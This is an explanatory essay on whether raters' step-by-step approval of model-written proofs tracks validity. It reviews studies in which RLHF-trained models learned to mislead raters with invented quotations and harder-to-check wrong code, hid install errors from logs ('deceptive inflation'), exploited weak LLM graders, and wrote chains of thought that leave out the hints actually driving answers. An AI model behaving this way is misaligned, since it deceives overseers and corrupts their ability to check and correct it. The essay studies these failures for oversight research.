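Crowdworkers gave longer answers higher scores for overall quality, up to the point where the answers became repetitive. This doesn't show that they missed more errors in longer answers.

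Step labels should make raters rely less on overall length, because they have to judge every line however long the solution is. The labels would probably reduce the influence of tone less, because a single line can also sound confident, for example if it opens with "clearly" or "it follows immediately".

Another part of the experiment suggests that raters' overall impression of an answer can influence judgements they are meant to make separately. Hosking and colleagues paired some prompts with answers to a different prompt, which made the answers irrelevant but their facts no less accurate. Crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, even though their instructions were to judge facts and relevance separately. A rater who likes the first half of a solution might similarly be too generous to the steps in the second half, although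 the experiment tested separate criteria rather than separate steps.

### Time and expertise

The crowdworkers had little reason to spend much time checking facts. They received £0.60 to check a pair of answers for several kinds of error. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. Workers could look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but few people could check every claim in two answers that quickly.

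In *Rapid Responding Increases Belief Bias*, Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) found that people who had to judge syllogisms quickly relied more on belief and less on logic than people who had no time limit. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* offers a likely reason. The researchers concluded from how long people spent inspecting the arguments that they notice when logic and belief conflict but need time to resolve the conflict.

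A rater's sense that something is wrong may not come from logic. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (2025) concluded that when people feel torn about an invalid inference, the conflict is probably between two quick impressions. In that case, more time would help only if the rater used it to work through the inference.

Labelling each step of a solution could relieve the time pressure on raters or add to it. A rater who marks twenty steps will probably spend longer on the solution than one who gives a single verdict, and a faulty step gets at least some attention. But OpenAI's guideline of about 30 seconds per step leaves little time to look up a theorem and check each of its conditions. The experiments on time limits used short syllogisms, so they don't show how long a rater needs to check a step in a proof.

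Experts differ from novices in how they read as well as in what they know. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of undergraduates and mathematicians as they read proofs. The undergraduates spent proportionately more time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians moved back and forth more often between consecutive lines, which suggests that they were working out why one line should follow from the other. Labelling each step requires every rater to do this, so it might help novices most, although the study did not test whether marking steps changes how novices read. Labelling can't supply missing knowledge. For example, a rater who doesn't know that a theorem requires a continuous function won't notice that a proof has applied it to one with a jump.

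## Looking correct and being correct once approval is rewarded

In the experiments on belief bias and confident prose, researchers fixed the arguments in advance, but training a model on approval makes the solutions that raters accept more probable. If raters overlook a certain kind of error, training rewards the model for making it. A rater can therefore become less accurate while judging in the same way as before, because the remaining errors are increasingly ones the rater misses.

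### How selection makes a good rater worse

Suppose a rater accepts every correct solution and 10% of wrong ones. If q is the share of solutions that are correct and f is the share of wrong solutions that the rater accepts, then

share of accepted solutions that are correct = q / (q + f(1 − q))

On easy problems, the policy might get 60 solutions out of 100 right. The rater accepts those 60 and 4 of the 40 wrong ones, so about 94% of the accepted solutions are correct. On hard problems, the policy might get 5 right. The same rater accepts those 5 and, on average, 9.5 of the 95 wrong ones, so about 34% of the accepted solutions are correct. The table shows how these figures change if training raises the false positive rate, f.

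| Wrong solutions the rater accepts | Correct among accepted, easy problems | Correct among accepted, hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 34% |
| 25% | 86% | 17% |
| 50% | 75% | 10% |
| 100% | 60% | 5% |

Training can raise f because the 10% is an average over many kinds of error. Suppose that of 1,000 solutions to the hard problems, 50 are correct, 855 contain a blunder that the rater always catches, and 95 contain a subtle flaw that the rater never notices. The rater accepts 145 solutions and judges 905 of the 1,000 correctly.

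Now suppose training works perfectly, so the policy writes only solutions like the accepted ones, in the same proportions. About 34% of its solutions are correct, up from 5%. The rest all contain the subtle flaw, and the rater accepts every one of them. The false positive rate has risen from 10% to 100%, and the rater's accuracy has fallen from 90.5% to 34%. Further training on this rater's verdicts can't help, because every solution now gets the same reward.

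This is an example of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Here the regularity is that accepted solutions are usually correct. It held for the model's earlier solutions, but training changes which solutions the model writes.

A real policy learns some things more easily than others. If it can learn to solve the problems, correct solutions will earn most of the reward, and the errors that raters miss may matter little. If it can't, it may be able to increase its reward only by avoiding the mistakes that raters catch. The argument therefore shows that f can rise, but experiments are needed to measure how much it does.

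Selection has a similar effect without any training. If all the solutions to a problem are wrong and each has a 10% chance of fooling the rater, the chance that at least one fools the rater is 81% with 16 solutions and 99.9% with 64. These figures assume that the chances are independent, but solutions by one model often share a flaw, so the true figures would usually be lower.

### A test with human raters

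Wen and colleagues measured this effect with human raters in three experiments. One used programming problems, and the other two used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For the QuALITY questions, the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The correct answer was the one that several people had settled on without a time limit.

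The models each had about 7 billion parameters: Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. Wen and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

- For one question-answering model, a reward model imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments for this kind of task.
- For the other, a more general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' responses and pick the better one.
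- For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests.

The raters were 35 experienced readers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and 10 students who knew Python well. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. All the raters earned more for correct verdicts, and they did not know whether a response came from the model before or after training. The table gives the results, with changes in percentage points.

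| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly improved in any of the three experiments. The researchers calculated false positive rates only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which items it got wrong can't explain the increase in false positives. A few gullible raters didn't cause the increase either, since between 71% and 90% of raters in each experiment made more errors on the trained model's output. Raters also didn't try less hard. Readers used their full three minutes on output from both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's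 programs.

The readers were not very reliable even before training. They were wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Raters who can check each claim properly might be harder to mislead.

As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness itself, judged by the known answers and the full set of programming tests. Correctness improved, and false positives increased much less than in the main experiments. The larger increase in the main experiments therefore seems to come from rewards that wrong answers can earn, rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

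### How the wrong answers became more convincing

In the question-answering experiments, the trained models became better at inventing evidence. One question was about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals. The original model defended the wrong answer with vague remarks about publishers' savings. The trained model invented quotations containing figures for the economic benefits, and the rater cited these figures as a reason for agreeing. In other cases, the model selectively quoted real sentences from the passage, which is harder to catch because the quotations are accurate.

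The arguments also became more consistent. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, so raters could see that something was wrong. After training, it more often defended the same answer throughout, which removed this warning sign without making the answer more likely to be right. Its errors in reasoning about cause and effect also became subtler.

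Wrong programs also became harder to recognise. Raters had often spotted them by familiar mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, but trained models made fewer of these. Their wrong programs had more tangled logic and were less often divided into small functions. Raters then relied more on running their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

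The models need not have intended to mislead, since the selection argument requires only that some wrong answers can earn the reward. Wen and colleagues call the effect "U-sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended" by the developers.

### Criticism of the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the training setup had serious faults. They found that the code cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens before giving them to the policy. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened passages, judged that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The policy therefore often couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't check the answer it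 gave, so the policy had little to learn except how to sound plausible.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the question-answering experiment that used the general reward, but switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the new model but again shortened the passages for the policy and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy barely rose above chance. Access to the full passage therefore accounts for most of the difference.

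This is strong evidence against reading the original result as typical of training on human feedback. It doesn't show that the effect disappears in a better setup, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human raters. At 72% accuracy, 28% of answers are still wrong, and those may have become more convincing, as in the example of the 1,000 solutions, where correctness and the false positive rate both rose. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training.

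Their criticism of the programming experiment is weaker because they did not rerun it. They found that the experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited answers to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense, unreadable programs that raters found hard to judge. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic in human evaluation. That fairly describes many raters' work, but the paper had not mentioned these restrictions.

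*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern of higher ratings and worse arguments in tasks other than mathematical reasoning. After training on human feedback, the share of responses with the top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test set called Marketplace, training also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true.

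Neither Wen and colleagues nor their critics used models close to today's strongest. A better model gives raters fewer wrong solutions to accept, but the errors in them may be harder to spot. These effects work in opposite directions, so results from older models can't safely be extrapolated to newer ones.

### When raters see only part of what happened

A reward model that scores an argument without access to the passage it discusses is an extreme case of judging from incomplete information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what training rewards when people judge behaviour from incomplete information. Its theory assumes that the rater knows what a good outcome is but has to guess which outcome occurred.

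In an example from Lang and colleagues, simplified here to use easier numbers, an AI assistant has to install software, and the rater sees only a log of messages. The assistant can install the software normally, and the log then shows either success or an error. It can install it with error messages switched off, so that a failure leaves no trace. Or it can skip the installation, which also leaves no trace. The installation succeeds 60% of the time. A success is worth 1, skipping 0, a visible failure −1, and a hidden failure −2 because the user has to discover the problem later.

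When the log is empty, the rater has to guess what happened. If the rater thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the assistant skipped the installation, the rater values an empty log at 0.25 × (−2) + 0.75 × 0 = −0.5. The table compares each approach's average value with how it looks to the rater.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
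|---|---|---|
| Installs with errors visible | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Installs with errors hidden | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.5 |

Hiding errors is the worst approach but looks like the best, so training will favour it. This holds as long as the rater thinks a hidden failure is less than 50% likely when the log is empty. A more suspicious rater would reverse the ranking. Raters seldom know exactly how often a model hides errors while its behaviour is still changing, though a perfectly rational rater who did know would not be fooled on average.

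Let G(s) be the true value of an outcome s, and G_obs(s) the value a rater would expect after seeing only the evidence that s leaves behind. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of mistake:

- Overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- Underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Training maximises the average of G_obs, while the developer wants a high average of G. *Deceptive inflation* occurs when a policy looks better than a comparison policy and makes the rater overestimate it more. For example, hiding errors looks 0.2 better than installing openly and raises the rater's average overestimation from 0 to 0.6.

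In *overjustification*, a policy reduces the rater's underestimation but gets worse results. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who could explain last week's work in 15 minutes of a weekly one-hour meeting with a supervisor and use the rest to plan, but spends the whole hour proving that the work was done. The supervisor learns more about the student's efforts, but the research suffers. An assistant overjustifies when it fills the log with details that the user would rather not read, because a suspicious rater might take a short log as a sign of skipped work.

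Their main theorem compares a policy that is truly best with one that only looks best. If what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, the policy that only looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is simple. For any outcome,

G_obs(s) − G(s) = E⁺(s) − E⁻(s)

The policy that only looks best has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the truly best policy, so its average G_obs − G is larger. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so on average the policy must lead to more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

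Lang and colleagues note that a model may mislead even people who see everything, if they don't fully understand it. A rater can see every line of a written proof, with nothing hidden like a deleted error message, and still be misled. The phrase "by a standard argument", for example, can be as ambiguous as an empty log. It may stand for a routine calculation or for a gap that the writer couldn't fill, and a rater who can't tell which has to guess. Overjustification also has a counterpart in step labels. If raters reject steps that they can't verify in 30 seconds, the policy may break every calculation into tiny steps, which makes the important step harder to find.

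### Models that stand in for raters

Developers often replace human raters with language models during training, as Shao and colleagues did for their proof-writing system. A language model doesn't get tired or run out of time, but presentation can mislead it too.

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts score 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7 and compared several ways of using a language model as a grader. The best, ProofGrader, used OpenAI's o3 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and combined five separate gradings. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average.

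The team then examined 50 proofs on which the grader had differed substantially from the experts. The proofs it scored too high typically followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, but their central claims were false. The grader also often treated a fatal error as a minor gap in justification. It scored proofs too low about as often, for example by deducting points twice for the same flaw. But training would encourage a policy to exploit only the grading errors that raise its score.

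Graders did worse without a reference solution or marking scheme. Without them, o3 gave poor proofs an average of 1.7 points more, and good proofs 0.8 points less, than it did with both. This narrows the gap in reward between good and bad proofs, which is a serious weakness for new problems because they have no reference solution.

Ma and colleagues also tested how well the graders could pick the best of several proofs. For each of 29 problems, o3 wrote 16 proofs, and a grader chose one. Experts' scores for ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14 out of 7, close to the 4.62 average for the proofs the experts scored highest. The choices of a simpler grader that only marked proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48. So a well-equipped grader can choose well from 16 proofs, but the team did not use it to train a policy, which would have been a much harder test.

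A model can learn to exploit a weak grader even when the grader has the correct answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on school word problems. A model three times as large graded its responses by comparing them with the correct answers. In one run, the smaller model learned to exploit the grader, and its true performance collapsed. The researchers suggest that unusual formatting, for example, can lead such a grader to reward a wrong answer. They prevented the collapse by changing the training method, and both models were tiny by current standards.

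Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted subtle errors, such as a lemma applied without justification. The resulting 48 proofs mostly read like good ones. Two human experts graded them independently on the usual scale of 0 to 7 and were within one point of each other on 85% of the proofs. None of the 20 language models agreed with the human grades as closely as the two experts agreed with each other.

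Ospanov and colleagues also had a language model plant errors in proofs, then criticise and revise its work until each proof deserved a chosen score. Experts who checked 50 of these proofs gave scores within one point of the intended score about 83% of the time. They evidently noticed most of the errors, so a fluent proof does not fool every careful reader. But these errors were planted to match a marking scheme, whereas a policy trained on raters' approval would keep whichever errors the raters missed.

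### Whether step labels limit the problem

Most of this evidence comes from judgements of whole answers. There is good reason to expect step labels to help, because a rater who marks every line must judge the faulty one, and a strong opening or believable conclusion can't make up for it. If a solution contains two invalid steps and the rater has an independent 10% chance of accepting each, only 1% of such solutions will pass. Step labels also identify which line to change, so training puts less pressure on the policy to make the whole answer more persuasive.

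Marking each step separately gives weaker protection against a solution with only one invalid step. Such a solution passes if the rater accepts that step, so separate marking helps only if it makes the rater more likely to catch the error. Training would then tend to favour solutions with a single flaw where raters are least likely to notice it.

Step labels would probably have different effects on the misleading features that Wen and colleagues found. They did not test this, so the table is an inference from how each feature worked.

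| Misleading feature | Likely effect of marking each step |
|---|---|
| Invented quotation | The rater can catch it by looking for the quotation in the passage |
| Selective quotation | Little help, since the line is accurate and the fault lies in what the model left out |
| Consistent defence of a wrong answer | Some help, if the rater checks the claims that the argument rests on |
| Subtle error about cause and effect | Substantial help, if one line contains the faulty inference |
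| Unreadable program | Substantial help, if raters may reject steps that they can't follow |

Selective quotation is the most difficult case because every line can be true. Paltering (misleading people with true statements) works the same way, as does a proof that omits a case. A policy that learns to avoid negative labels can leave out the line where it would have gone wrong. The rater then has to notice that something is missing, and marking the lines that are there helps only a little.

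Step labels can also increase the amount of selection. For example, Uesato and colleagues' policy kept the best-scoring of 96 versions of each step. Suppose that all 96 are invalid but each has a 1% chance of scoring high enough to pass. If the chances are independent, at least one will pass 62% of the time. In practice, some of the 96 will usually be valid and may score higher. The risk of selecting an invalid version is greatest at the hardest step, where the policy may not generate any valid ones.

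The results so far are fairly encouraging. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the PRM's advantage over other methods kept growing as it chose from more solutions, up to 1,860 per problem. If its errors had been easy to exploit, a larger pool should eventually have led it to pick convincing wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues' policy also made few reasoning errors after training with the PRM, with errors in 3.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer.

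Neither result settles whether reasoning that looks correct is still correct once approval is rewarded. The 1,860 solutions came from a model that had not been trained to score well on the PRM, and an answer key showed only whether the final answers were right. Uesato and colleagues trained a policy, but on school mathematics, and their measured error rate would not reveal kinds of error that their raters all tended to miss.

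Wen and colleagues leave open whether more detailed feedback would limit the effect they found. To test this directly, researchers could train two policies on the same hard proofs, basing one policy's rewards on raters' labels for each step and the other's on their verdicts on whole proofs. Raters would judge proofs from before and after training. Experts who had not supplied any training labels would then check the proofs, with no time limit, for invalid steps that the raters had accepted. If the raters' false positive rate rose less for the first policy, step labels would have limited the problem. The experts would also need to look for missing cases, since a policy could reduce its invalid steps by leaving out difficult cases.

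## Whether the reasoning shown is the reasoning used

Even a rater who catches every invalid step judges only the model's written steps, which may not have produced the answer. The fraction problem is a standard school exercise, so a model may have seen it in its training data along with the answer. It could then recall x = 14 before writing six correct lines of algebra that end there. A rater would be right to mark all six lines positive, because the labels concern whether each line is correct and follows from what came before, not how the model came to write it.

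A chain of thought is *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning that led the model to its answer. Valid and invalid chains of thought can each be faithful or unfaithful.

| | The text matches what produced the answer | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The model works through the algebra and gets 14 | The model recalls 14, then writes correct algebra |
| Invalid | The model makes two sign slips that cancel out and gets 14 | The model recalls 14, then drops a minus sign to reach it |

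The two solutions in each row can be identical word for word, so no rater could tell them apart by reading.

People also find answers in one way and justify them in another. A mathematician may guess a theorem from examples and prove it later, and the proof is just as good. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. Developers who reward a chain of thought often want it both to show how the model found its answer and to justify that answer, since they hope that better written arguments will come with better reasoning.

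### Changing or removing steps

Researchers can only partly interpret a model's internal calculations, so many tests of faithfulness rely on its observable behaviour. For example, researchers can alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) explains that if the answer does change, the model is not ignoring the text.

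The simplest alteration is to cut the text short. *LIFT* (2025) measures the effect of removing step i and everything after it as

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Here q is the question, a is the answer, r₁ to rₙ are the steps, and p is the probability the model assigns to the answer. Suppose a model assigns 14 a probability of 0.98 after reading the whole solution to the fraction problem. If the probability is still 0.95 with every step removed, the score for the first step is 0.03, so the text made almost no difference. If the probability falls to 0.02, the score is 3.89, and the answer depended heavily on the text. A low score doesn't prove that the model recalled the answer, because it might have done the algebra internally.

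Researchers can also put a mistake into a step. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses up to five altered versions of each solution and deletes all the steps after the altered one. Otherwise, a correct later line could reveal the original answer. In the fraction problem, a researcher might change the fifth line to 5x = 6x − 16 and delete the last one. A model that relies on the text should then answer 16. If it answers 14, it either ignored the altered line or corrected the mistake, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

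A changed answer also shows only that the text can affect the answer, not that it did when the model wrote its own solution. A model that recalled 14 the first time might still answer 16 when a researcher gives it an altered solution to finish.

The exact words a model chooses might also carry information that their meaning does not, and no rater could follow reasoning encoded this way. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested for this by paraphrasing the reasoning, which should destroy any encoded information, and concluded that encoded reasoning, if there was any, contributed little to the models' accuracy. This is reassuring for step labels, which depend on what a line means, though the models were early ones.

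How much a model relies on its written reasoning may also depend on how developers have it reason. *Question Decomposition* found that models needed relatively little of an ordinary chain of thought to reach their final answer. When models instead broke a question into smaller ones and answered those, mistakes inserted into the reasoning changed the final answer much more often.

### Planting a hint

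Another approach is to influence the model's answer and check whether its chain of thought mentions the influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which a model first answers a multiple-choice question normally. The researchers then ask again, adding a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is a randomly chosen option the model had not picked. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to B. The hint probably caused most of these switches, so a chain of thought that argues for B without mentioning the professor seems to have left out the real reason.

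Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews the research, reports that cues such as a pattern in the position of the right answers systematically influenced the models Turpin's team tested, although the models' explanations never mentioned them. It also describes a later comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the comparison used only one kind of hint.

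Many current models write a long passage of "thinking" and then a separate answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave misleading hints to open-weight models of this kind, which anyone can download and run. In 11.8% of cases, the model did not acknowledge the hint in either text. More often, the thinking mentioned the hint and the answer left it out. A rater's view of the model's reasoning therefore depends on which text the developer shows them, and a rater who marks only a finished proof sees none of the thinking before it.

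The hint test can be wrong in both directions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint might lead a model to reconsider option B and find good reasons for it, and a text giving only those reasons would be incomplete but not false. The paper also warns that a text can mention a hint that had no influence on the reasoning, so searching for the word "professor" may mislead.

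### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Planted hints are artificial, and models might behave better without them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Sometimes a model answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. Preliminary evidence suggested that the model leaned towards yes or no from the start and produced an argument to support that answer.

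This happened at rates of up to 13% among the commercial models tested. The rates were far lower for the best reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on. These models are now old. The low rates are still encouraging, but they cover only unfaithfulness that leads to contradictions, so the test would miss a model that recalled the right answer to both questions and then made up its reasons.

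When a model says yes to both questions, one answer may well be right, and the argument for it may be valid. A rater who saw only that answer would have good reason to accept it, even though the model would have argued just as readily for the opposite.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found models using subtly illogical steps to make a speculative answer to a hard mathematics problem look rigorously proven. Step labels can help because the flaw is in the text, where a careful rater can find it.

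### Text as working memory

Writing out reasoning can be part of doing it, although these results can suggest that the real reasoning happens elsewhere and the text only reports it. Someone who multiplies 4,728 by 3,956 on paper hasn't already done the calculation in their head. They write down partial products because they can't hold them all in memory, and then add up what they have written.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes a similar argument about language models. A model performs a limited number of successive operations to produce each word, which then becomes part of its input for the next one. If a task needs a longer chain of operations, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them. So some of the reasoning on hard enough tasks must pass through the text.

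*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested how far this is true of eleven models. The researchers gave the models hints that had to be decoded, for example by multiplying large numbers or solving a deductive puzzle, and measured how much each model needed a written chain of thought to decode them. For multiplication, most of the models needed one. GPT-5.5 needed it only partly, scoring 0.44 to 0.56 on the paper's measure of necessity, and Claude Opus 4.8 barely needed it, scoring at most 0.12. Most models could solve the deductive puzzles without writing anything, but gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, relied strongly on its chain of thought.

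Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on both the model and the task. A strong current model probably doesn't need the six lines of the fraction problem, but a long proof is much more likely to require written steps. The study also found that models tended to write out their reasoning even when they didn't need to, at least when nobody had told them to conceal it.

When a model does build on its text, step labels apply to the reasoning itself. If it writes 5x = 6x + 14 and works from that line, a negative label on that line identifies a mistake that affected the answer. Even then, a model can write out every calculation it needs and still leave out why it chose its method, or why it was inclined towards a certain answer before it began.

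### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

Rewarding reasoning for how good it looks to raters could make it a less accurate account of how the model reached its answer, because training would favour text that raters like, whether or not it was accurate. This gives developers a reason not to reward the chain of thought at all, particularly if they also read it for signs of misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out initial guidelines for training by reinforcement learning. One is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists this practice as "Prevent training on chain-of-thought", which, taken literally, would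 also rule out rewards based on human raters' labels for the same text. The guidelines describe what developers should do and don't show how consistently OpenAI does it.

Anthropic's record shows that the rule against training on the chain of thought is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* draws on the company's own disclosures. A technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed it in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6. Redwood attributes the exposure in the older Opus 4 to unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training, and adds that protecting readable reasoning was not a top priority because Anthropic did not rely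 much on it in its risk assessments.

To check for such errors, Redwood suggests changing only the chain of thought in a sample of episodes and seeing whether the reward changes. If it does, the grader must have access to the reasoning.

This practice conflicts with the original form of process supervision, in which raters marked the chain of thought itself. It still allows step labels on a proof that the model submits as its answer, as long as raters don't mark the thinking that preceded the proof. However, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models don't sharply distinguish their thinking from their answers, so that rewards for the answers also shape the thinking. He offers this as a guess, and considers it a bigger influence than the accidental exposures.

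### When the difference matters

When people want only the proof, it hardly matters whether the reasoning shown is the reasoning the model used. A mathematician who wants to use the theorem needs to know only that the proof is valid, not whether the model found it by careful work, memory or luck.

Faithfulness matters much more if the reward is meant to make a model reason well on new problems. Suppose the denominator in the fraction problem is 8 less than 3 times the numerator, instead of 7 less. The correct line is then 5x = 6x − 16, and the answer is 16. A model that solved the original by algebra can use the same steps with one number changed. If the model instead recalled 14, it has no answer to recall for the new version, and its six positive labels on the original don't show whether it can work one out.

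Those labels may still have helped. Training on them makes the model more likely to write correct lines of algebra, and a model that often writes correct algebra may come to use it. But a derivation is easier to write when the answer is known, because a result other than 14 reveals a mistake. On a new problem, the model has no known answer to check against. A developer can learn more about whether the model uses the algebra it writes by testing it on problems with altered numbers than by paying for a second set of labels on the old ones.

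A right answer, even to a new problem, shows that the model's process worked but not that the written reasoning describes that process. That is enough for someone who just needs the answer, but someone who reads the reasoning to find out why a model recommended one treatment over another could be misled. The text may give sound medical reasons when the model was following a suggestion in the question.

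## When raters' approval can track validity

A rater has nearly every advantage on the fraction problem. Each line takes seconds to check, the rater knows the answer, and a mistake usually shows in the line where it happens. An attentive rater would probably have rejected an invalid line, so their approval tracks validity closely. Developers mostly need labels for harder work, where raters lack several of these advantages.

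### Five conditions and where they fail

Short steps help because the rater can keep a whole inference in mind, but dividing an argument more finely leaves more steps to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he found with the company's model Claude, is about 17 million lines of code. At 30 seconds a line, roughly what OpenAI allowed its raters per step, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need about 70 years to check it. Alpöge considers a printed version far too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

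Checking against a known answer catches some mistakes that raters miss, but open problems have no known answer. Even when there is one, matching it is only weak evidence that a model's reasoning is valid. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) points out that guessing the short answer to an Olympiad problem is often much easier than deriving it. In the paper's tests, GPT-5 answered 65.6% of 400 short-answer questions correctly, but earned only 20.0% of the points on 30 hard problems where experts graded the whole proof. The two sets contain different problems, so bad reasoning behind correct answers explains only part of the gap.

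Some results that no rater could have produced are easy to check. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) recounts that in August 2026 Alpöge and two others, working with Claude, announced Hadamard matrices for the twelve sizes below 2,000 that nobody had been able to construct. The smallest has 668 rows. A computer can check it almost at once by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, regardless of how the model found it. It therefore matters less whether raters could have produced a result than whether they can check the whole argument for it.

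Marking steps separately works best if each error stays within one step. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, and a day later it withdrew three of them because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Someone who checked each line of a dependent manuscript only against the line before it could have found every inference valid.

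Raters give more accurate labels when they can decline to judge. Suppose a rater is right about 95% of 60 easy proofs and 60% of 40 hard ones, or 81% overall. If the rater skips the hard proofs, accuracy rises to 95%, but the developer has no labels for the proofs where they are most needed for training. OpenAI's instructions instead required raters to reject whatever they couldn't readily follow, which supplies the missing labels but penalises valid arguments that are merely difficult. Both policies also depend on raters noticing when a proof is too hard for them to judge.

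Raters don't always notice errors. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems with unpublished solutions. The company at first thought the model's proof for the second problem was likely correct. After the official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians, it concluded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the proof was wrong. Disagreement led to a correction here, but the people best placed to find the error had already solved the problem, which nobody has done for an open problem.

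When raters judge a long proof of a new theorem, they have no known answer to check it against and too many steps to read, and the proof may contain errors that don't appear in any single line. In principle, raters can still abstain or correct the proof, but abstaining leaves the hardest work unlabelled, and correcting requires someone who can find the flaw. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that evaluators may need help from models once tasks approach expert difficulty. Researchers have tried several kinds of help.

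### Critiques written by a model

Confirming a flaw that somebody has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI relied on this difference in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a model to criticise summaries, and people looking for flaws in those summaries found about 50% more when they were shown the model's criticisms. The researchers also found signs that large models recognised flaws they left out of their criticisms, so a model that reported no flaws might still have detected some.

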